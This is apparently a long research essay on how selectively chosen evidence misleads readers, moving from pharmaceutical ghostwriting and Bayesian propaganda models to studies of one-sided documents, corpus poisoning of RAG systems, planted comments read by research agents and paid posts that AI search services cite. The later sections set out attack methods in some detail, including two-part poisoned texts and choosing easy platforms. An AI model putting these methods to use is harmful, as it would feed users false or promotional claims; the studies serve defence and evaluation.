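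The emails do leave open whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while Bayer points to regulators around the world who concluded that it is not carcinogenic. But a regulator or farmer who relied on the 2000 review was relying partly on its authors' independence. If Monsanto's employees wrote it, anyone who treated it and Monsanto's own assessment as two separate opinions counted the company twice. That is a serious defect even if the review's conclusion was right. It is less clear whether retraction was the right remedy. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received expressions of concern and lengthy corrections over undisclosed ties to Monsanto, but were not retracted.

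Kaurov and Oreskes traced citations to the paper, but a citation doesn't show that an agency would have decided otherwise without it. According to the retraction notice, the paper had a significant impact on regulatory decisions for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency's response suggests a smaller role, at least today. A spokesman said that the agency reviews more than 6,000 studies to reach its conclusions and that its new assessment will not rely on the retracted paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

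### Conflicts of interest in guidelines

Clinical guidelines turn studies into advice, so doctors don't have to weigh the studies themselves. The people who write guidelines often have financial ties to the companies affected. In 2011, Jennifer Neuman and colleagues examined 14 US and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol and found that 150 of the 288 panel members, or 52 percent, had a financial conflict of interest. The share was 16 percent on panels with government sponsors and 69 percent on the others.

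It is harder to show that these ties change the advice. In 2020, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts recommended the product 1.26 times as often as guidelines without such conflicts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. The data are compatible with conflicted guidelines favoring a product anywhere from 7 percent less often to 69 percent more often than others, so they don't establish that conflicts bias recommendations or that conflicts are harmless.

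The same team combined the guidelines with advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. The estimate was again 1.26, but the larger sample narrowed the interval to 1.09 to 1.44, which excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. Across all four types of expert advice combined, financial ties are associated with more favorable recommendations. It remains uncertain whether the ties cause the favorable recommendations, because a company may seek out experts who already like its drug.

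A sponsor can benefit from a guideline without writing any of it, as Eli Lilly did with drotrecogin alfa, its drug for severe sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2001 based on a single large trial, in which 24.7 percent of treated patients died within 28 days, compared with 30.8 percent of those on placebo. The agency's outside advisers had split 10 to 10 on whether to approve it.

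In 2006, Peter Eichacker, Charles Natanson and Robert Danner described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how Lilly had marketed its sepsis drug, drotrecogin alfa. After sales fell short of its hopes, the company hired a public relations firm. The resulting marketing effort included support for the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, in which medical societies worked to reduce deaths from sepsis and published treatment guidelines. Lilly supplied more than 90 percent of the campaign's early funding. The 2004 guidelines recommended drotrecogin alfa for patients at high risk of death. They graded this recommendation B on a scale from A to E, and graded the one for prompt antibiotics E.

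The grades came from the scoring system, which rewarded large randomized trials, and Lilly had paid for one. Nobody had run a trial that withheld antibiotics from people with sepsis, since that would have been unethical, so antibiotics, one of the most important treatments, were graded lower than a new and expensive drug. The guideline panel stated that industry had no input into the recommendations and did not attend the meetings. That may well be accurate, because the company's trial and the grading rules were enough to produce the result.

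In 2011, a second trial, in about 1,700 patients with septic shock, found no benefit, and Lilly withdrew the drug. The panel that gave the 2004 advice had followed the main trial available, as the regulator had, so the drug's later failure doesn't prove that money corrupted the advice. Eichacker and colleagues documented what Lilly paid for and what it hoped to gain, but no one can say what the panel would have recommended without Lilly's money.

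### Intent and effect

The documents leave little doubt about what the companies wanted. DesignWrite told Wyeth it would "Position the product appropriately to influence prescribers". The evidence that prescribers responded is much weaker. Fugh-Berman writes that marketing messages in journals "almost certainly contributed" to the widespread use of hormones by women who had no medical need for them, and Lacasse and Leo repeat a similar judgment about injuries and deaths from rofecoxib. Both are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement.

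The history of hormone therapy is consistent with more than one account of how much ghostwritten articles influenced prescribing. The drugs were already popular in the 1980s, before DesignWrite began work on them. Adam Hersh, Marcia Stefanick and Randall Stafford reported in 2004 that US prescriptions had fallen by more than a third after the Women's Health Initiative published its results in 2002. Ghostwritten articles continued to appear, but they evidently could not outweigh a large and well-publicized trial. They may have mattered more before the trial, when doctors had little other evidence, or they may have kept prescriptions from falling further after it.

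Measuring the effect is difficult because a journal article becomes available to every doctor at once, which leaves no comparison group like the one in the Larkin study of sales visits. Seeding trials are easier to study because only some doctors take part. In 2006, Morten Andersen, Jakob Kragstrup and Jens Søndergaard compared 10 Danish general practices that took part in a company's asthma trial with 165 that did not. The participating practices increased their use of the sponsor's asthma drugs by 6.7 percent relative to the others (95 percent interval 3.0 to 11.7), while their adherence to treatment guidelines did not change. The practices had chosen to join the trial, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

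## Can true but selected evidence mislead a careful reader?

An interested party can often influence readers by passing on only some of the honest research that independent scientists produce. It doesn't have to hide who wrote an article, as Wyeth did with its ghostwritten articles, or misdescribe data, as the published report of Study 329 did. In 1954, a research committee set up by US tobacco companies sent a pamphlet that emphasized studies favorable to the industry to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to test whether this method could work even on readers who reason correctly from everything they receive.

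### A propagandist who never lies

In the model, scientists compare a new treatment with an old one that works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, the scientists who favor the new treatment try it on a fixed number of patients and share the results with colleagues. Policymakers start out skeptical and do no research, but they hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did worse than the old one. In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

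Suppose the new treatment succeeds 55 percent of the time, and a reader knows only that the true rate is either 55 or 45 percent. Twenty teams each test it on 20 patients. By chance, about 25 percent of such studies will show fewer than ten successes, so the propagandist can expect to have five studies like this. Suppose those five show 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7 successes.

Bayes' rule tells the reader to multiply the odds that the treatment is better by the probability of the result if the rate is 55 percent, divided by its probability if the rate is 45 percent. For x successes in n patients, this ratio simplifies to

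(0.55 / 0.45)^(2x − n)

A reader who begins undecided and sees only the five forwarded studies ends up almost sure that the treatment is worse.

| Study forwarded | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% |
| 9 successes in 20 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 9 in 20 | 0.67 | 31% |
| 8 in 20 | 0.45 | 17% |
| 8 in 20 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 7 in 20 | 0.30 | 3% |

All 20 studies together would typically show 220 successes in 400 patients. That result multiplies the odds by about 3,000 and brings the same reader to 99.97 percent confidence. Every study is reported honestly, and the arithmetic is right in both cases. The reader's only mistake is treating the five studies as a fair sample.

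Hearing from scientists directly helps. An average study has 11 successes and multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so it takes nine average studies to cancel the five forwarded ones. This calculation counts a study twice if it reaches the reader both directly and through the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues include this double counting in their main model because repetition does add weight in practice, and they found a weaker but similar effect without it. If more scientists join the field and the reader still consults the same few, the extra studies can mislead the reader further by giving the propagandist more to choose from.

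Large studies leave the propagandist much less material. With 200 patients per study, only about 7 percent of honest studies show fewer than 100 successes. If two studies of that size had covered the same 400 patients, there would be an 87 percent chance that the propagandist had no misleading result to forward. With 20 small studies, that chance is about 1 in 300. A propagandist who pays for research therefore wants the smallest studies possible. In the extreme case, a sponsor runs 1,000 single-patient studies and publishes only the 450 or so failures, so the treatment appears never to work. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues argue that forwarding other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and readers can't dismiss the studies as industry work.

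They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result from each side in every round. The policymakers' beliefs still moved toward the truth, but they were never more accurate than when the journalist reported two results at random, and were often less accurate.

Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't show the tobacco campaign worked this way. The policymakers in the model also never suspect that anyone has selected what they read, and such suspicion could change the outcome entirely.

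### Why silence should count as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them, and a buyer who knows this. Suppose that products have grades from one to five, all equally common, and that each seller can prove the grade or stay silent. If buyers took silence to mean an average product, a three, every seller with a four or five would prove it. Silence would then come only from grades one to three, which average two, so sellers with a three would prove their grade as well. Sellers with a two would then do the same, and buyers would know that any seller still silent had a one. Economists call this unraveling. A buyer who assumes the worst about anything withheld forces the seller to disclose everything.

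The same suspicion protects the reader of the five studies, if the reader knows how many studies exist. Suppose the reader realizes that the propagandist forwards every study with fewer than ten successes and no others. Each missing study must then have had ten or more. This happens 75 percent of the time if the treatment is better and 41 percent if it is worse, so each missing study multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by about 1.84.

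| Studies that exist | Studies withheld | Belief after seeing the same five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 3 | 14% |
| 11 | 6 | 51% |
| 20 | 15 | 99.6% |

The same five papers can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how many other papers exist. Milgrom states that his result assumes the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He leaves aside the case in which nobody can check how many facts the seller has.

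The unraveling stops partway if the sender may have no information. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) sets out the standard reasoning. Silence can then mean concealment or ignorance, so the sender discloses only results above some threshold. In the example of the five grades, suppose that half the products have never been tested. The silent products are then the untested ones, which average three, and those whose sellers are hiding a one or a two. Buyers value a silent product at about 2.6, so the sellers with low grades gain by staying quiet, because buyers can't tell their products from untested ones.

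Concealment is even easier when the sender has several results. In a 1985 model by the economist Dye, any disclosure proves that the sender is hiding nothing else, but a company that has run an unknown number of trials can't prove this by showing one. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) models people who pass verifiable signals to their successors and finds that they become more selective as communication gets easier.

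Limited attention has a similar effect. Milgrom also showed that if a buyer can take in only k of the seller's N facts, the seller can be expected to present the k best. A buyer who understands this assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one shown. Real readers are often less wary. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders showed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A doctor reading about a drug seldom gets such feedback.

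Even an unsuspecting reader can reach the right decision if rivals with opposite interests both supply evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites work on a jury that naively treats the evidence before it as a random sample. When both litigants pay to produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information. But this requires an opponent with the money and motive to supply the evidence the other side left out, which is rarely the case for cheap generic drugs.

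Suspicion can also hurt the reader, who may turn down good offers. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer choosing which policy to offer someone who can only partly tell whether it would harm her. If she judges poorly enough, both of them do better when the policy is picked at random than when the proposer chooses it.

### Selection before the research begins

Suspicion about missing studies doesn't help a reader when no studies have been withheld. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher. Scientists prefer different methods, often for their own good reasons, and some methods tend to produce results that suit a sponsor. The sponsor funds researchers who already use those methods. With more money, they publish more and train more students, who go on to use the same methods.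 These methods spread further because the system rewards productivity.

Weatherall and colleagues recount a case from Holman and Bruner about a class of heart drugs. Studies of whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats found them highly successful, but later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased the risk of dying. Industry had funded studies of heartbeats but not of deaths. Suppose ten laboratories work on such a drug, five with each method, and funding triples the output of the five that measure heartbeats. The literature will then contain three favorable studies for every unfavorable one, even if every laboratory publishes everything it finds.

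Selected research can mislead readers even when it is sound. The tobacco industry's research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound work linked asbestos to lung cancer, because a second cause of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes. Public registration of trials lets readers see which studies exist, but it would not reveal a problem here, because a reader would have to ask which studies nobody had funded.

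### One-sided documents and language models

An AI system that answers from retrieved documents is in much the same position as the policymakers in the model. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 210 contested questions about public policy, technology and social institutions. They added documents that argued for only one side to the collection that the system searched. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 252 to be supported by their sources and clearly one-sided.

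Another model classed each answer as in favor (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the score is the average. A score of +0.37 means there were 37 more answers in favor than against per 100 questions. When the added documents averaged 6.4 percent of the for-and-against material on a topic, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.12 with supporting documents and −0.13 with opposing ones. The effect grew steadily with the share of added documents. Yang and colleagues also compared several remedies at a share of 18.9 percent.

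| What the model received (share of 18.9%) | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Top five, with a warning that they may be unbalanced | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two documents for, two against, one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| The balanced five, with the warning | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, also leaned toward whichever side had the extra documents, though Google's Gemma moved only slightly when the documents were opposed. The warning alone achieved little, probably because a warned model still lacks the other side's arguments. Supplying those arguments worked much better. A fixed quota suits questions with no accepted answer, but where one side is right, it would slow the model down, as the even-handed journalist slowed the policymakers.

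This experiment doesn't show whether a model would notice the gap on its own, because the prompt told every model to answer only from the supplied documents and not to ask for more on the grounds that the evidence was limited.

Slanted evidence doesn't always change the answer. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), an automated fact-checker used mock documents slanted for or against each of 500 claims to search for evidence. The slant substantially changed which documents it retrieved but barely changed its verdicts. With a negative slant, no verdict category shifted by as much as 0.8 percentage points. The claims may have been easier to settle than Yang's contested questions, and no interested party had chosen the documents in the collection.

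A larger number of records can also outweigh a higher success rate. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models records of good and bad outcomes for two groups and asked them to choose one. With equal numbers of records, the models preferred the group with the higher success rate in seven of eight settings. When the group with the lower success rate had more records, they chose it significantly more often in seven of eight settings. An interested party could exploit this by publishing many true reports of a mediocre product.

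Models also fill gaps with guesses. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models selections of truthful posts about six news events, then asked whether the posts supported a rumor that none of them established. Twelve models accepted the rumors more than 65 percent of the time. In one case, posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and a model concluded with 88 percent confidence that there were 13 hostages. Such a rumor may turn out to be true, but the models erred by treating a plausible connection as established. Checking each post for accuracy would not have caught this error.

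Sometimes the AI system itself selects the evidence. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let two models search for evidence on 200 medical review questions. The available studies stayed the same, but supporting studies came first in one condition and opposing studies came first in another. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average finding in the studies the models opened differed by about 0.24 between the two orders. The researchers could correct part of this gap statistically, but only because they had a full list of the available studies, which an agent on the open web doesn't have.

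Giving a model balanced sources doesn't guarantee a balanced answer either. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions. The answers repeated selectively framed facts from some political sides more than from others, and newer or larger models were no less biased. Methods meant to reduce the bias worked largely by making the answers shorter. Deciding which facts are slanted takes some judgment, and the human raters agreed only moderately.

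### Can a model tell what is missing?

In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did badly when asked directly to identify removed text, and did worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, which fits the hypothesis that a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates pieces of its input to each other, has nothing to attend to where text is absent.

More recent work supports this. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. When two items were missing, the models recovered them only 10 to 15 percent of the time, although they readily proposed additions to lists that were already complete. More capable models were more willing to add items but no better at finding the missing ones.

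Medical evidence poses a further difficulty because readers have to judge the studies they have as well as look for missing ones. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compared 24 models with expert reviews and found that the models struggled with uncertain evidence and showed no skepticism toward badly designed studies.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined AI systems that check clinical notes for errors. A panel confirmed 32.2 percent of the wrong doses these systems flagged, but only 6.1 percent of the omissions. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission leaves no text in the note for the checker to quote. An automated search for better instructions found that it partly helped to have the checker list what the note should contain and then look for each item. This requires knowing what a complete record looks like. Readers of drug trials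 can get at least part of such a list from public registries, but product reviews and forum posts have nothing comparable.

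## How does planted text get into an AI system's sources?

A one-sided document can tilt an AI system's answer only if the system retrieves it. Yang and colleagues made retrieval easy in their experiment by adding documents to a collection they controlled. An outsider has to get a text into the collection and then get it to rank above most of what the collection already holds on the question. How hard that is depends on who can write to the collection and how much other people have written on the subject.

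### Writing into a closed collection

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds texts to a document collection so that a RAG system gives an answer the attacker chose. The attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a wrong answer for each, R₁ to R_M, and adds a set of texts Γ to the collection D. Zou and colleagues state the aim as

maximize (1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

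Here E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts the retriever picks for question Qᵢ from the enlarged collection, and LLM(…) is the model's answer given those texts. The term 1[…] equals 1 when that answer is the one the attacker chose and 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of questions the system answers as the attacker wants.

An outside attacker sees neither the other documents nor the inside of the model, so they can't directly work out a text that meets both the retrieval and generation conditions. Zou and colleagues instead wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. The generation part makes the false claim. They tested it by giving it to a model as the only source and rewrote it until the model gave the chosen answer, usually within two or three attempts. The retrieval part makes the text easy to find. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can repeat the expected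 question there, because the retriever selects texts by their similarity to the question. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can also adjust the wording to raise the similarity score.

A comparison using one set of questions and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages shows why a planted text needs both parts. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so every retrieved text could be a planted one.

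| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Questions with the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% |

Across three question sets and eight models, the two-part texts succeeded on 88 to 99 percent of questions, even when the attacker had no access to the retriever. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and a test on 21 million Wikipedia passages gave similar results. A large collection offers little protection because a planted text competes only with the few passages closest to the question.

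These rates come from tests in which the model was given almost nothing except planted text. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about five of them planted, the attack succeeded 41 percent of the time. The success rate was also lower, at 52 to 72 percent, against an agent that ran its own searches. The models tested, which include GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now several generations old. The scoring also slightly overstated success, because it counted any reply that contained the attacker's chosen answer, even if the reply rejected it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's replies by hand on one question set, the success rate fell from 97 to 92 percent.

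The weakest assumption is that the attacker can write to the collection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia documents, and they also mention company insiders and websites that a system collects automatically. The assumption is reasonable for a collection gathered from the web, but much less so for a hospital's own library of guidelines, where an attacker would need an employee's help or a document that the hospital chose to import.

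The attacker must also anticipate the question, but not its exact wording. When a model rephrased the questions before the search, texts written for the original wording still succeeded on 79 to 93 percent of the questions.

### One document instead of five

Five planted texts on one question can easily outnumber the honest ones. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that for most of the 50 ordinary questions they examined, fewer than three of the top five retrieved passages supported the correct answer. They considered it unrealistic to assume an attacker could outnumber those passages, so they allowed only one planted text per question.

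Limited to a single planted text, the *PoisonedRAG* method succeeded on 48 to 83 percent of questions, depending on the model and question set. The study's own method, which presents the correct answer as out of date, succeeded on 84 to 98 percent. The retriever found the planted text nearly every time with either method, so the difference came from how the model responded to it. The study's method worked about as well when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

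A single planted document can also work on questions that require several facts to answer. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) found this with six models in *One Shot Dominance*, mainly using factual questions and public sources such as Wikipedia. *One Shot Dominance* leaves open whether the method would work on open-ended questions, or on private collections where someone checks each document.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors, using planted texts of at most 100 words. No attack was the strongest on every model, so a success rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the risk for a system that uses another.

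Many working systems are also harder to get into than these test systems, because they cut documents into chunks and rerank the results. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives the cutting:

retention = (similarity of the best chunk to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

In tests by Nie and colleagues, a reranker reliably passed a chunk on to the model only when retention was at least 0.70. With the smallest chunks, documents from three published attacks, including *PoisonedRAG*, had median retention of 0.30 to 0.34, and all of them fell below 0.70. Nie and colleagues then wrote documents in which each passage made sense alone, and median retention rose to 0.81. But chunking should mainly hinder long documents. The false claims in the original *PoisonedRAG* experiments were about 30 words long, so claim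 and question together would normally fit in one chunk.

Most of these experiments used general-knowledge questions. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) argues that a collection's subject matter affects its security, which would make it risky to assume the same rates for a medical or legal library.

### Pages that agents keep returning to

On the open web, a new page may never reach an agent that invents its own search terms. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied a way around this, which is to add a comment to a page that agents already retrieve. They rate each page u by its recurrence:

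ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Q is a set of questions on one topic, |Q| is the number of questions, and R(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q. A Reddit thread that the agent retrieves for 12 of 16 questions about canceling an internet contract has a recurrence of 0.75. The score measures how often the agent retrieves a page, not how much it relies on that page.

The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, meaning pages on sites where the public can post, and more than half of those were on Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. The number of these repeated pages varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 of them on canceling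 Comcast service but only one on weight-loss supplements. The overall figures probably overstate how common user-generated pages are, because the researchers drew the 11 topics from a list they had selected for likely forum discussion and potential harm.

The 13-word test described earlier for Co-STORM covered all three agents. The researchers used software to add the praise for an invented product or business to the search result for the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often on that topic, and they posted nothing online.

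| Agent | Altered result came back | Report cited the page (all runs) | Report named the invention (all runs) | Report named it (runs where the result came back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

In the last column, 38 to 51 percent is the share of reports that mentioned the planted text, counting only runs in which the page was retrieved. The paper's abstract gives the same numbers as the share of reports that cited the text, but the column counts mentions, not citations. Across all runs, someone who planted one comment could expect a mention in 22 to 37 percent of reports on these topics.

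Altering three pages instead of one raised the mention rate across all runs to between 33 and 46 percent, partly because searches returned at least one altered page more often. The rate also varied by topic. When a search returned an altered page, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 percent of reports, compared with 0 to 30 percent for an invented cryptocurrency investment.

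The main test assumes that the planted words appear in the short extract a search engine shows with each result. A commenter can't count on that, because the search engine picks the extract. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The team altered three pages per topic. Planted text made up at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, yet the agents named the invention in 18 to 31 percent of all runs, and in 30 to 53 percent of the runs where they retrieved an altered thread.

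All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, so newer systems may respond differently. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without publishing false text on the live web, but they counted the sources these agents cited for the same questions. User-generated content made up 12.1 percent of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's low figure may mean that its agent rarely retrieves such pages, or only that it rarely cites them.

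After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements said people were already trying this on them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then collected 460 questions from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances, most of which lacked regulatory approval. They ran the questions through Co-STORM with a result altered to promote a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the altered result for 99 questions (21.5 percent), and 46 reports named the compound, which is 10 percent of all reports and 46.5 percent of those where the agent had received the planted text.

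In the earlier test, the system almost never retrieved the altered page for the two supplement topics. The retrieval rate was higher for the new questions, possibly because they came from Reddit, which makes a matching Reddit thread more likely to exist. The rate depends heavily on which questions people ask.

### Posting on the live web

The simulated comments never had to get past a moderator or wait for a search engine to index them. Liu and colleagues tested those steps by publishing real posts and checking whether ten AI search services picked them up. Four of the services (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mostly cite English-language sites or a mix of English and Chinese ones, and the other six are Chinese services.

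To decide where to post, the team first asked all ten services the same 120 questions in March 2026. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites, and more than a third of the citations came from Grok. Twenty sites received 70.8 percent of the citations on Baidu's Wenxin. DeepSeek's citations were the most widely spread, but its top 20 sites still received 20.5 percent of them.

Several services favored their owners' sites. Wenxin gave 24.4 percent of its citations to sites belonging to its owner, Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on the other services. Doubao gave 25.9 percent to sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance. The services also differed in which sites they cited most. On average, the overlap between two services' top 20 was equivalent to six or seven sites, so a post placed to reach one service may never reach another.

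Many of the favored sites let ordinary users publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites. Both steps were easy or moderately hard on 15 of them, and 18 platforms reviewed posts within minutes or showed no visible delay. Reddit was among the difficult ones, because new accounts need approval points from other users before they can post freely and moderators delete a lot of content. These barriers could make the simulated attack on research agents harder to carry out in practice, because it relied mostly on Reddit pages and assumed that the comment would stay up.

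The team then published 27 articles on nine platforms, covering three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained traceable markers, such as made-up statistics. Eight of the ten services cited an article on the invented concept within seven days.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing one, after the first citation | Answers repeating a marker, after the first citation |
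|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmer debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table count only answers from the day a service first cited an article onward, so they leave out earlier days and every service that never cited one. Over the whole week and all ten services, 17.5 percent of the 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5 percent repeated a marker. Answers that cited an article did not always repeat a marker. After Perplexity first cited an article on the invented concept, 37 percent of its answers on that topic cited one, but none repeated a marker.

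A second round used ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a toy, with three posts on each. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 percent cited a post and 28.8 percent repeated a marker. Nine of the ten topics got at least one citation. The exception was an aroma storage box, whose name the services seem to have misread. DeepSeek never cited a planted post in either round. In the first round, Qwen cited articles on the other two topics but never on the invented concept.

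### Where there is little competition

Most of these topics were invented, so the planted posts had few or no competing pages. A question on which little has been published is called a data void, and a few pages can dominate its answers. The planted post about sleeping pills had to outscore a safety notice, but almost any relevant post will rank highly on a subject nobody else has written about.

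The programmer debate is the best test of what happens when other people have already discussed a question. Planted articles on it received 16 citations in the first week. If the 1,004 answers were split about evenly among the three topics, roughly 5 percent of the answers on the debate cited a planted article and about 1 percent repeated its made-up claim. Liu and colleagues point out that the topics differed in more than competition, so they can't say how much of the drop came from rival pages. They also avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons, so their results don't show how easily a post could get into an answer about a medicine, which journals, regulators and manufacturers have already written a great deal about.

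Where an article was posted made a large difference even when there was little competition. For five little-known travel destinations, the team wrote pairs of similar articles and put one on a site that AI search services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The researchers then added more posts to the other sites. In the best case, one of those sites appeared after 20 posts. In the worst, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog went uncited for a week. These results don't establish how many extra posts it generally takes to make up for a rarely cited site, because each pair involved a different destination and combination of sites.

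Publishing more articles on a favored site seemed to increase citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on the Chinese site Sohu received 24 citations across the ten services, while a topic with 20 articles received 128. Each article count was tested with a different invented topic, so the topics themselves may explain some of the increase. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles.

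Removing a post didn't always remove its influence. The team deleted its 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing the ones about the invented concept for the remaining four days of the test. The service may have been reading saved copies or an index it had not yet updated.

### A $14 purchase

Companies now sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI answers mention or cite it. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique on one AI search service, Doubao. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated the made-up details in its answer.

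The vendor used existing accounts whose earlier posts covered unrelated lines of business. Four of the purchased posts went to Toutiao, which the researchers had rated as hard for newcomers because it requires an account with at least 1,000 followers. A buyer can therefore get past some barriers that would stop a new account. But this was one purchase from one vendor, aimed at one service, and no one else had published anything about the technique.

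## What makes a model believe and repeat a document?

Planted text that reaches a model often has no effect on the answer. The research agents described earlier, for example, often retrieved praise for an invented product and then left the product out of their reports. The effect of retrieved text depends on its wording, its position, the names in it and the content of the other documents.

### Early experiments on persuasive pages

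In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave language models web pages that disagreed about contested questions and looked at which side the answers took. A page's relevance to the question mattered most. Features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, made little difference.

The same year, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues published the paper that founded GEO. They rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured each page's visibility. Visibility is roughly the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing the page, with earlier sentences counting for more. Adding quotations worked best, raising visibility by about 41 percent to a score of 27.2, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Adding statistics gave a score of 25.2, which works out to a gain of about 31 percent.

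The two teams measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though quotations and statistics are much like the references that had little effect in the first experiment. A page can supply more of an answer's text without changing the answer's conclusion, so a gain in visibility isn't evidence that the model believed the page.

### The same edits on newer engines

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Experience to Skill*, tested the nine edits again on newer models. They kept the list of retrieved pages fixed and replaced one page with its edited version. The table shows the page's visibility after the edit, measured by word count, as a multiple of its visibility before. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each have two figures because the team used two sets of questions.

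| Edit | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 1.33, 1.29 | 1.03, 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Cite credible sources | 1.08, 1.65 | 1.22, 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Add statistics | 0.92, 0.98 | 1.25, 1.19 | 0.78 |
| Use an authoritative tone | 1.29, 0.82 | 0.98, 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Improve fluency | 0.78, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.78 | 0.66 |

Adding quotations was the only one of the nine edits that raised visibility in all five comparisons. Adding statistics lowered it in three, and making the prose smoother lowered it in all five. The ratios have no error margins, so those close to 1, such as 1.03 or 0.98, may be due to chance.

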